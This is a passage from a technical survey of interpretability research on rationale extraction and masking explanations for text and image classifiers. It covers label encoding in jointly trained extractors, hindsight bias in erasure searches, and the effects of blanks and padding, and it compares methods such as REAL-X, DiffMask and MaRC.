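Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this gap into a definition. A rationale encodes the label if

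P(label | these words, and the extractor selected exactly them) ≠ P(label | these words)

The right-hand side uses only the fact that the text contains the words in those positions. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.95 and the right-hand side is 0.70, so the rationale encodes. The definition also covers the word-counting model, because knowing that a review begins with "Eddie" barely helps predict its label, but knowing that the extractor stopped after "Eddie" is enough to determine it.

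### Why joint training rewards codes

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that a code can be the best solution to the training problem. They studied methods that train an extractor and a predictor together on any kind of data, so a feature may be a word, a pixel or a laboratory result. Two well-known examples are L2X, which limits the number of features selected, and INVASE, which penalises each selected feature.

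Their first lemma applies when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as categories. If the training objective penalises every additional feature, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The proof assigns each category its own feature. The extractor infers the category and selects the matching feature, and the predictor identifies the category from the feature's position, whatever its value. The predictions are perfect, so selecting a second feature would only increase the penalty.

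Similarly, when the label is uncertain, the extractor can encode probabilities in the combination of features it selects. A 400-word review has 79,800 possible pairs of words, which is more than enough to encode the probability of "positive" to four decimal places.

The second lemma is about control-flow features, which only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means a heart scan is the informative test, while a normal level means a chest X-ray may be more useful. If each branch relies on a different set of features, the best solution leaves out the control-flow feature. The predictor can infer the troponin result from whether it received the scan or the X-ray, so leaving troponin out doesn't reduce accuracy and avoids part of the penalty.

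Puli and colleagues use a small example that makes the effect easy to calculate. Let a, b and c be fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c = 0. An extractor that shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 allows its predictor to be right 90% of the time. Someone who knew only the value of a, and not why the extractor chose it, would be right with probability

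0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.70

The other 20 percentage points come from c, which never appears in the rationale.

### Testing for codes with another predictor

The lemmas describe the best solutions, which training may never reach. To see what happens in practice, Jethani and colleagues built an independent evaluator called EVAL-X, a classifier trained on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being blank. It never trains on the extractor's selections, so it can't learn the code.

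They tested several methods on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each method, they used the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a classifier given the full image. Their own method, REAL-X, has a predictor that also trains on randomly blanked inputs. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X with joint training.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
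|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel per image. Its predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time, while EVAL-X did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. One pixel can't show which of ten digits someone wrote, so almost all of L2X's accuracy must have come from the pixel's position. REAL-X and BASE-X differ mainly in how the predictor trains, so comparing them helps show the effect of that training. REAL-X has an advantage in this test because its predictor learns the same way as the evaluator, EVAL-X. But two radiologists who ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays also preferred REAL-X, giving it an average rank of 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

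In the tests of control-flow features, each input was eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh decided which of two formulas produced the label. Across three such datasets, REAL-X selected the eleventh number for every input, L2X for 24% to 62% of inputs, and INVASE for 38% to 47%. REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE but fewer than L2X. On one dataset, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, 1.3% of INVASE's and 22.0% of L2X's.

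However, a rationale can pass the EVAL-X test without being faithful. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) produced rationales for film reviews using nothing from the classifier but its predicted label. They selected the ten words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X reached an accuracy of 83.7% on these words, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass the test they had set. The words scored well because they do support the label, and EVAL-X measures how well words predict the label, not whether the classifier used them.

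Puli and colleagues proved that a rationale with the best possible EVAL-X score can't encode, but below that maximum, an encoding rationale can score higher than one that doesn't encode. In the coin example, an evaluator that ignores the code is right 70% of the time when the encoding rationale gives it a or b, but only 50% of the time when a non-encoding rationale always gives it c. The score they propose, STRIPE-X, subtracts from EVAL-X a large penalty for any information that the choice of features adds beyond the features' values.

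Tests with STRIPE-X showed that REAL-X itself encodes when it can select only one feature. On simulated data similar to the coin example, it followed the a-or-b pattern for at least 80% of inputs. On a picture task where it could show only one of four patches, it followed the corresponding pattern for every picture. This is consistent with the earlier result that REAL-X always selected the control-flow feature, because it could select several features there. Showing both a and c raises its predictor's accuracy from 70% to 90%, so training favors including c. When it can show only one feature, it shows a or b. REAL-X's predictor can't read the code, but its extractor can still choose what to show based on a feature it leaves out.

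The language model Llama 3 did much the same without a separate extractor. Puli and colleagues gave it short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. Each review ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked for the sentiment and all the words that determined it. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

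### Do rationales survive a change of synonym?

Zheng and colleagues checked whether the extractor's choices make sense to people. They trained Lei and colleagues' model and the HardKuma model on single sentences from film reviews, then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "narrative" for "story". Human raters checked 100 of these replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged. They considered the original rationale still adequate in all 91.

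Zheng and colleagues found that when replacing a word left the model's prediction unchanged, the rationale still changed in about 34% of cases for HardKuma and 23% for Lei and colleagues' model. Usually only one word entered or left the rationale. In Lei and colleagues' model, 78% of these changes affected the replaced word itself, but in HardKuma over 70% affected other words, often five or more positions away. The HardKuma figures may overstate the problem, because any word with a mask value above 0 counted as selected, so a tiny shift in that value could count as a change.

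They also asked graduate students with machine-learning knowledge to study ten examples of a model's selections before and after a replacement. The students then chose which of two options showed the model's real selections in new examples. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would get 40 on average. Guessing would do at least this well about one time in six, so the study provides no good evidence that the students understood the extractor, though it is too small to rule out that they understood it a little.

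If replacing a word changes the rationale, and that word is outside the rationale both before and after the replacement, then the extractor's choice depended on a word it didn't show. This doesn't prove that the choice encoded the label or that the predictor used such a code, because an extractor with two equally good phrases to choose from might switch between them for trivial reasons.

Stability also doesn't prove that a rationale is faithful. The word-counting model would pass this test perfectly, because its extractor selects the same one or two positions as long as a synonym leaves the hidden classifier's prediction unchanged. Zheng and colleagues didn't run the test on post-hoc methods, so their results don't show that trained extractors are less stable than a mask search.

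### How to prevent hidden reasons

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, argue that it doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is that the extractor reads features that it then leaves out. They illustrate this with two features, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label:

| First feature | Second feature | Label | What the predictor receives |
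|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | First feature = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Second feature = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Second feature = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The predictor can give the right label every time, even though the extractor drops five of the eight values. Without a code, it would need both features to be sure of the sum. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that an extractor leaks no information exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. The extractor in the table breaks this condition. The first feature is 1 in both the first and third rows, but the extractor shows it only in the first, so its choice depends on the hidden second feature.

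Their method, SUWR ("sequential unmasking without reversion"), meets the condition by never giving the extractor the full input. It starts with every feature masked. In each round, the extractor decides whether to stop and which features to reveal next, using only those it has already revealed, and it can't hide a feature again. Features outside the final selection therefore can't have influenced the selection, which rules out both the word-counting code and the "Iran" example.

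The drawback is that SUWR's first choice can't depend on the input. Checking troponin first may be sensible for every patient in a spreadsheet of medical data, but the decisive sentence in a film review could be anywhere. SUWR might learn to start with the closing sentence and read more if that is inconclusive, but everything it reads becomes part of the rationale.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but replaces hidden features with random draws from the data instead of a fixed blank. The paper illustrates the problem with blanks using a café whose profit depends on sales of hot drinks on cold days and iced drinks on warm days. If the extractor hides the temperature only on warm days, the predictor learns that a blank means "warm", and the temperature disappears from the rationales for those days. Hide&Seek uses the same blending formula as MaRC, but with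 a random value in place of the padding, so the predictor can't easily distinguish real values from random ones.

In tests where one feature determines which others matter, Hide&Seek and REAL-X typically identified that feature for 100% of inputs, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. The proof that Hide&Seek leaks nothing applies only to an ideal version with strict yes-or-no masks and replacements that fit the selected features. The working version uses in-between mask values and draws each replacement separately. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in practice, even with correlated features, but they tested numerical tables and images, not text. In text, a predictor would recognise the replacements much more easily, because they would be random words in the middle of a sentence.

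Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps. In their predict-select-verify scheme, a classifier first makes its prediction from the full text. An extractor then selects words, and the classifier runs again on those words alone to check that it makes the same prediction. Because the extractor runs after the prediction is made, it can't affect the prediction or reduce accuracy. The scheme guarantees only that the selected words support the prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that these words include all the evidence.

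Zheng and colleagues object that the verification step runs the classifier on texts with most words masked, where its output may be arbitrary. They also think that the rationale should come before the prediction. The extractor should collect evidence for every category without bias, in a way people can understand, and leave the decision to the predictor. Their objection to the verification step is serious, but putting the rationale first doesn't by itself prevent the extractor from deciding before the predictor does, as their own word-counting example shows, and only a restriction like SUWR's prevents that.

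### What carries over to a fixed classifier

MaRC follows the first two steps of predict-select-verify, and the sufficiency score serves as the third. Its classifier finished training before the search began, so it could not learn a code in which one selected word means "positive" and two mean "negative". The same is true of L2E-MaRC, which trains an extractor to imitate MaRC's masks. Its training doesn't reward a code, because the extractor learns only to match MaRC's output and the classifier never adapts to it. The risk of a learned code therefore comes from training the predictor on the extractor's selections, not from training an extractor.

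A fixed classifier can still have accidental biases that a search can exploit. For example, Carton and colleagues' classifier favoured "no attack" even when the text was empty. This is the absence-of-evidence code, although nobody trained the classifier to use it.

More generally, Hsia and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a fixed evaluator can try the words of a review one by one until a single word produces the desired label. They also tested this without direct access to the evaluator. They trained four similar evaluators and used them to choose one word per review, and the real evaluator's accuracy on these words was 84.0%. A search for words that preserve a prediction can therefore succeed without finding the words that led to it.

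Puli and colleagues describe a kind of encoding that could arise this way. Suppose a review says the writer's day was "terrible" and the film was "not great". A classifier might predict "negative" because of "not great", yet respond even more strongly to "terrible" on its own. A search for the shortest sufficient rationale would then return "terrible", which isn't about the film. MaRC's complement term works against this, because the text outside the rationale would still include "not great" and the classifier would still predict "negative" from it. To lower the probability of that prediction, the mask would have to include "not great" as well, though it might also keep "terrible".

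The complement term should also help with the "Iran" example. If a classifier predicts "negative" mainly because of the country, a mask that keeps only "disappointed" leaves "Iran" in the complement, so the classifier still gives "negative" a high probability when it reads the complement alone. A search that checked only sufficiency would not penalize the mask for leaving out "Iran".

MaRC's behavior with control-flow words is harder to predict. Suppose a review calls the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", then tells the reader to swap the adjectives, and the classifier correctly predicts "positive". "Resplendent" may be enough to preserve that prediction without the instruction. The complement term might bring the instruction back into the rationale, because the text left outside would then plainly call the film hollow. Puli and colleagues didn't test mask searches, but a particular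 case is easy to check by deleting only the instruction from the full review, as occlusion does. If the classifier relied on the instruction, the prediction should reverse.

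## If a word can be removed, did the classifier ignore it?

A mask search can also wrongly leave out words that the classifier used. Erasure methods treat a word as irrelevant if removing it doesn't change the prediction. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that this reasoning suffers from hindsight bias. The search starts from the finished prediction and looks for the least text that would reproduce it, but the classifier had to process the text before it had an answer and may have used words that the search removes.

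### Counting 8s and 1s

To test for this bias, De Cao and colleagues trained a small network whose workings they could establish. It reads up to ten digits and answers questions such as "Are there more 8s than 1s?", where the digits being compared vary from question to question. The first layer takes one digit at a time, together with the question, and outputs a hidden state, which here is an internal list of two numbers. A recurrent layer then reads the hidden states in order and updates a running memory, from which the last layer computes the answer. The network was right more than 99% of the time on new sequences.

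Each digit's hidden state had only two numbers, so they could plot it. A straight line separated the digits named in the question from all the others, so the first layer evidently marks which digits matter. The recurrent layer must then do the counting, since the network would otherwise be unlikely to be right so often. They concluded that a correct explanation gives equal credit to the hidden state of every digit named in the question and none to the rest.

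They measured each method's distance from this answer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two ways of sharing out credit are identical and can't exceed 0.69. Exact erasure, which searches for the smallest selection that preserves the classifier's output, averaged 0.27. Integrated gradients also averaged 0.27, and the noise-based search from *Restricting the Flow* averaged 0.18. DiffMask, their own method, averaged 0.00.

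### One digit out of five

For the sequence 8 8 8 1 1 5, the answer is "yes" because there are more 8s than 1s. A single 8 with the other digits blanked out also gives "yes". If we remove that 8 from the full sequence, two 8s and two 1s remain, and the answer changes to "no". That one digit is therefore both sufficient and comprehensive, although the network counted all five 8s and 1s. An explanation that gives that 8 all the credit has a divergence of 0.42 from the correct explanation.

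This example treats the output as yes or no, but real classifiers output probabilities, which give a search more information. Suppose the probability of "yes" is sigmoid(2d − 1), where d is the number of 8s minus the number of 1s. The full sequence has d = 1 and a probability of 0.73. The last column of the table shows the first two terms of the objective that MaRC's search tries to minimize.

| Digits kept | "Yes" from the kept digits | "Yes" from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | MaRC's first two terms |
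|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.46 | −1.0 |
| 8 8 8 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.72 | −5.0 |
| 8 8 8 1 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.46 | −1.0 |

With graded probabilities, the single 8 no longer scores highest. MaRC's complement term favours keeping all three 8s, and the sparsity penalty for the two extra digits is only about 0.2. But the bottom row, which contains exactly the digits that the network counted, scores no better than a single 8. Keeping the 1s lowers the probability of "yes" for the kept digits and raises it for the complement, which no longer contains them. A search that optimises these probabilities will therefore leave out counter-evidence, however much the classifier relied on it.

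Requiring the search to match the original probability, instead of raising it, doesn't solve the problem. A single 8 gives a probability of 0.73, exactly the same as the full sequence, so it is still the smallest match.

The same thing can happen with words. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple program that rates a beer by adding up scores for its aspects. The review mentions an "amazing appearance" (+1), a "good smell" (+0.6) and a "bad taste" (−0.6), so the total is 1. The smallest sufficient subset is "amazing" and "appearance". The explanation omits the smell and the taste because their scores cancel out, even though the program treated all three aspects the same way.

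### How DiffMask works

DiffMask trains small networks to predict which words the classifier can do without. In the version that masks words, it works as follows:

1. The classifier reads the full text and computes a hidden state for each word at each layer.
2. At every layer up to a chosen one, a small network reads each word's hidden state and votes to keep or drop the word. One vote to drop it is enough.
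3. The program replaces the dropped words with a filler, runs the classifier again and compares the new output with the original.

Training adjusts the small networks and the filler, but not the classifier, over the whole dataset. The aim is to

minimise the number of words kept, subject to D(original output, output on the masked text) ≤ m

where D measures how different the two outputs are and m is the permitted difference. The goal is the same as in erasure, but the small networks have to apply one general rule to every text.

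This rules out the single-8 solution in the digit task. The first layer handles each digit separately, so the three 8s have identical hidden states, and no rule based on those states can keep one 8 and drop the others. A rule that dropped every 1 would preserve the answer for 8 8 8 1 1 5 but change it for 8 1 1, where the correct answer is "no". The rule that works across the dataset keeps all the 8s and all the 1s.

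The task therefore suits DiffMask unusually well. In BERT, each hidden state also contains information from the surrounding words, so two occurrences of "good" can have different states. Near the top of the network, the states may already contain most of what determines the prediction. A small network that reads them could then use information about the eventual prediction to drop evidence that mattered in lower layers.

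DiffMask's explanations also depend on the layer. Given only the digits' initial representations, which don't yet include the question, DiffMask keeps all six digits of our example. Once the first layer has combined them with the question, it drops the 5. This helps in studying how a decision develops, but it complicates the idea of a single set of words that the classifier "used", since the network had to process the 5 to leave it out of the count.

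De Cao and colleagues also applied DiffMask to a 24-layer BERT model that answers questions by marking part of a text. One question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the text says they practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. Erasure keeps little more than the answer and drops the question, because a model that receives only "Stanford University" has nothing else to mark. But the model is unlikely to have ignored the question when it read the full text. DiffMask keeps the question, the word for practising and the names of the other candidate places. It drops the Marriott only after 13 to 16 layers.

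The evidence is weaker for these real models because no one knows the correct explanation. On a sentiment task, DiffMask masked 46.3% of the input tokens, and the classifier's F1 score hardly changed, going from 37.9% to 38.3%. This shows that the classifier didn't need the masked tokens to reach this level of accuracy, but not that it ignored them. DiffMask also allowed a large change in the classifier's output. For a classifier with two categories, the same limit would allow a probability of 0.95 to fall to about 0.50.

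DiffMask explains an existing classifier without changing it, as MaRC does, and needs no human highlights. But it requires a trained model to select the words, which Brinner and Zarrieß say is unnecessary. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which proposes another way of learning masks, describes mask learning as resource-intensive and potentially unstable, partly because the sparsity penalty and estimated gradients make it hard to tune.

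### How much is due to training?

The digit experiment compares DiffMask with quite different methods, so it can't show that training across inputs made the difference. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), from the same group, ran a better-controlled comparison in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*. They introduced GraphMask, a similar method for networks that process graphs (nodes joined by connections). In their counting task, a central node has 6 to 12 coloured connections, and the network predicts whether one colour outnumbers another. A correct explanation keeps every connection of either colour and no others. They tested GraphMask both as a network trained over many graphs and as a fresh search on each graph.

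| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GraphMask, searched per graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained across graphs | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The two versions of GraphMask have the same objective, but the per-graph search missed about three quarters of the relevant connections. When the answer is "yes", the search can preserve it by keeping a single connection of the winning colour. When the answer is "no", the search can drop every connection, because the network also outputs "no" for a graph with no relevant connections. The comparison is strong evidence that optimising a mask separately for each input can produce hindsight bias and that training across inputs can prevent it.

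But integrated gradients needed no training and reached 90.8. Its score benefited somewhat because Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose the cut-off between relevant and irrelevant connections using validation data with known answers. Methods also only had to identify which connections mattered, while the digit test required equal credit for everything that mattered, which may be why integrated gradients did so much worse on the digit test. Even so, the 90.8 shows that a method without a trained explainer can find most of the evidence on both sides.

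In the graded version of 8 8 8 1 1 5, removing one 8 lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.46, removing one 1 raises it by 0.22, and removing the 5 changes nothing. Occlusion thus finds all five counted digits and shows whether each one counts for or against "yes". Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, confirmed this on a network that counts the letters a and b. Hao set the network's weights by hand, so its workings were known. Occlusion and integrated gradients both gave positive scores to one letter and negative scores to the other. A mask value between 0 and 1 can't express that a word counted against the prediction.

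Schlichtkrull and colleagues also found signs of hindsight bias in a real question-answering network with three graph layers. About half of the connections that the trained GraphMask kept were in the bottom layer. Of those that the per-input search kept, 0.4% were in the bottom layer and 91.0% were in the top layer. Yet removing the bottom layer's connections lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. Integrated gradients had succeeded on the counting task, but here it assigned only 11.3% of its credit to the bottom layer.

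### When the filler gives the answer away

De Cao and colleagues also tested DiffMask itself without training it across inputs, using a BERT sentiment classifier and masking its hidden states rather than its words. When DiffMask searched on a single sentence, it masked every hidden state at every layer, and the prediction stayed the same.

The explanation is the filler, which DiffMask learns along with the mask. If the classifier predicts "positive" for a sentence, a search on that sentence alone can find a filler that keeps the prediction "positive" even when it replaces every word. A filler shared across thousands of sentences with different labels can't preserve all their predictions this way.

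MaRC can't fail this way, because its filler is BERT's padding symbol, which the search never changes. De Cao and colleagues tried a third version that is closer to MaRC, with no training across inputs and no learned filler, and report that it had trouble finding meaningful patterns. This isn't strong evidence against MaRC, because that version still masked hidden states and lacked MaRC's complement term and smoothness penalty, and the results are heatmaps without scores.

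Hindsight bias doesn't depend on a learned filler, though. The 1s in 8 8 8 1 1 5 can be replaced with an ordinary blank, and MaRC's objective favours removing them. Training a network on MaRC's masks wouldn't necessarily help either. L2E-MaRC's higher comprehensiveness is separate evidence that training across inputs can improve a mask, but if MaRC always leaves out counter-evidence, the network will learn to do the same. DiffMask avoids this particular problem because it learns from the classifier's responses.

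### What a sufficient subset does tell us

One reply to De Cao and colleagues is that a minimal sufficient subset shows how little of the input would have been enough for the classifier's decision, and was never meant to list everything the classifier used. The method in *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) finds a small subset that keeps the classifier's output above a threshold, masks it, and looks for another, until what remains no longer supports the decision. Each subset is a separate piece of evidence that is sufficient by itself for that decision.

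*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that image classifiers identify objects correctly from small sets of pixels that look like nonsense to people. This matters to anyone deciding whether to trust such a classifier, even if the classifier also used other pixels when it had the whole image.

A minimal subset is sometimes also closer to the actual computation than the alternatives. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a program that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7, and the minimal subset is "nice". The Shapley method gives "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, because "good" would have mattered if "nice" had been absent. But the program stopped at "nice" and never checked for "good" on its own.

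In another of their examples, the Shapley method does better. The program scores a beer's taste by linking each adjective to the nearest aspect that the review mentions. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. If we blank out the first "amazing" and the word "smell", the program links the second "amazing" to the taste, so "Tastes" and the second "amazing" are sufficient together. A search for a minimal subset could return these two words, but the program didn't use the second "amazing" to score the taste in the full review. The Shapley method gives the second "amazing" only 0.08, against 0.42 for the first.

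Stricter definitions of sufficiency bring the two questions closer together. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a subset "super sufficient" if it and every larger subset containing it are sufficient. A single 8 fails this test because adding the two 1s changes the answer to "no". With blanked digits, the smallest subset that passes is 8 8 8, which still contains no 1s.

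*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes a robust form of sufficiency, in which the prediction must survive changes to all the other features. If the other positions can hold any digit, even the three 8s aren't enough, because the remaining three positions could all be 1s. The smallest robust subset is 8 8 8 5, which includes the 5 because it fills a position that could otherwise hold a 1. This subset is a reasonable answer to what guarantees a "yes", but it includes a digit that the network didn't count and excludes two that it did.

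Carter and colleagues' collections of subsets don't solve this problem either. For 8 8 8 5, their procedure would list each 8 separately. For 8 8 8 1 1 5, it would stop after one 8, because the remaining digits no longer give "yes". Carter and colleagues also show that, for a classifier that adds up weighted features, the subsets never include evidence against the decision. Their claim that a decision "can be unequivocally attributed" to the collection is therefore too strong. The collection shows which parts of the input are enough to produce the decision, but the decision on the full input may have involved much more.

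The reply therefore defends minimal subsets as a tool but gives up part of the claim that they are faithful. Faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, concerns the reasoning behind the actual prediction. A sufficiency test shows how the classifier responds to a different input, and we need a further reason to think it responded to the same words in the same way when it had the full text. Even a word the classifier never needs may have influenced its prediction. *MinShap* (2026) makes the same distinction for statistical models, where a feature can contribute a lot to a prediction and still be redundant because other features contain the same information.

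How much this counts against MaRC depends on what its masks are supposed to show. Brinner and Zarrieß designed it to hide whatever the classifier doesn't treat as a sign of the chosen category. By that standard, it would be right to leave the 1s out of an explanation for "yes". But Brinner and Zarrieß also want explanations to accurately represent the basis for the decision, and the 1s were part of that basis, since one more 1 would have changed the answer.

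MaRC takes the category as an input, so a user can partly remedy this, without any training, by running it again for "no". In our example, the objective for "no" is lowest, again at −5.0, when the mask keeps the two 1s and removes the 8s. Together, the two masks contain all five digits that the network counted, but neither shows that the network compared the two counts to get its answer.

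## Do masked texts show how the classifier treats ordinary ones?

The digit examples assumed that a blank has no effect, but real classifiers may react to blanks. MaRC's search and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores all require running the classifier on texts with many words blanked out. For a classifier trained on complete reviews, these texts are out-of-distribution (unlike its training data). If the probability of "positive" falls when we blank out "marvelous chemistry", the classifier may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may only have reacted to a strange gap in the sentence.

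### Missing evidence or strange input?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. A common image network, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs, classified 76.68% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the dataset's average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most photographs, and the first network failed mainly because it had never learned to ignore the replacement colour. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement is uninformative only if the model has learned during training to treat it as uninformative.

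They built this retraining into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). In every training and test image, they replace the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, then train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure how far accuracy falls. They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they had removed all 12 useless features and started on the informative ones. On photographs, integrated gradients and two other basic gradient methods did no better than a random ranking.

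ROAR tests retrained networks, but the explanations describe the original one, a problem that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It also evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't check the explanation of one review. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a finished importance map often improved its ROAR score, even though the processing couldn't add information about the model. They attribute this to a bias in ROAR towards blurry maps. MaRC did worse than attention weights in Namazov and colleagues' broadly similar retraining test on legal cases. A bias towards blur probably doesn't explain that result, since it would presumably have helped MaRC's smooth masks.

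### What people expect an explanation to tell them

Hase and colleagues think the usual objection is too weak when the aim is to explain one trained classifier. In that case, replacing certain words must have caused the change in its output, because everything else stayed the same. A classifier trained on texts with blanks might have given a different output, but it would not be the classifier being explained.

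Hase and colleagues argue that people who read that a word was important expect this to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data. But the training data contain no blanks, so the classifier's response to blanks depends largely on factors such as its random initial weights and the training settings. They call explanations based on this response "socially misaligned", borrowing Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people take them to convey.

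Their example is a BERT model that classifies single words, trained on a dictionary of positive and negative words. To explain a prediction, we replace the word with BERT's mask symbol, which stands for a missing word. The altered input is then the mask symbol alone, whatever the original word was, so

importance of the word = p(word) − p(mask symbol)

The second term can't come from the training data, because the dictionary doesn't contain the mask symbol. Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that both give "marvelous" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one gives the mask symbol 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, the importance of "marvelous" is 0.45 for the first and 0.05 for the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

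An auditor of a particular classifier wants to understand any accidents of its initialisation that affect its decisions on ordinary texts. The classifier's reaction to the mask symbol plays no part in those decisions, because ordinary texts don't contain the symbol. The argument therefore also bears on faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

### Is padding really empty?

Brinner and Zarrieß answer this objection by arguing that padding does occur in training, regardless of a text's content or label, so the network learns to ignore it.

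This holds only in part. Programs add padding to make the texts in a batch equally long, so it normally comes after the last word, and a text that fills BERT's whole input has none. Programs also usually hide padding from attention, the mechanism by which each position in the network receives information from the others. If Brinner and Zarrieß hid the padding when they trained their classifier, it had no effect on predictions, and the network never had to learn that it was empty. If they left it visible, their premise is more plausible, but the network would still have learned about padding only at the ends of texts.

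MaRC puts padding between words, often in long stretches. It presumably also makes the padding visible to attention, because a word with a mask value of 0.6 is a blend of the word and padding that the network has to process. The search uses these blends at every step, and they match no real word and are even less familiar to the network than padding.

Brinner and Zarrieß add noise and favour smooth masks partly to guard against such problems. This should stop the search from relying on a finely tuned blend, but padding in the middle of a sentence remains unfamiliar to the classifier. Their scores aren't an independent check, because they are computed by replacing words with the same padding symbol. A mask could therefore score well because the classifier reacts oddly to padding.

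The later film-review experiment is somewhat reassuring, though. Keeping only the top words of a random ranking lowered the correct label's probability by 0.227 on average, about half the roughly 0.46 expected from blanking everything. The classifier thus still got useful information from many heavily padded reviews, whereas ResNet-50 failed almost completely on its altered photographs. But the 0.227 is an average over 19 lengths and 200 reviews, so it can't show that the classifier reacted normally to any particular mask.

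The choice of filler can greatly affect accuracy. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on two datasets, ten of each per dataset, and removed the same random words in five ways. Accuracy held up best when they hid the words from attention or replaced them with the mask symbol. On film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when they replaced the words with a row of zeros than when they used the mask symbol. When a language model filled the gaps with plausible words, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method.

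Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered texts are to the classifier, but this is doubtful for texts filled in by a language model. If the language model turns "a marvelous film" into "a dull film", the new text is ordinary, but the classifier should change its answer, which lowers accuracy. For the other fillers, the comparison suggests a simple change to MaRC, fading words out by reducing attention to them instead of blending them with padding. Hase and colleagues did not test visible padding, so how much this would help is unknown.

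### Confident predictions from nonsense

A search can also end with a selection that means nothing to people. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. One network answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla. It still gave the right answer when the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

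This was typical. In reading comprehension, the shortened questions averaged 2.27 words. People who received them scored 31.7 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 80.6 for people who received the full questions. In a task with questions about pictures, shortening the questions lowered human accuracy from 76.1% to 40.6%. When people compared a shortened reading-comprehension question with an equally short random selection of words from the same question, they preferred the shortened one only 53.7% of the time.

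Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't make a network less confident on meaningless inputs. Their example is the Broncos question that De Cao and colleagues later used to test DiffMask. The paragraph names both teams' practice grounds, so nobody can answer the question without the word "Broncos". Yet that word ranked as the least important, and the network stayed about 90% confident after its removal. They see this as a fault in the network. An explanation that leaves out "Broncos" correctly shows that the word hardly affected the output.

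These examples are weaker evidence against MaRC than they seem. The paragraph or picture stayed complete, so the network could often find a likely answer with little help from the question, whereas MaRC applies its mask to the whole text. Input reduction also tries only to preserve the prediction, while MaRC has a complement term that would penalize a rationale like "did", because the network would presumably give the same answer to the rest of the question. But both methods take a long series of steps that each depend on the classifier's reaction to an increasingly unusual input, and this is what leads to trouble.

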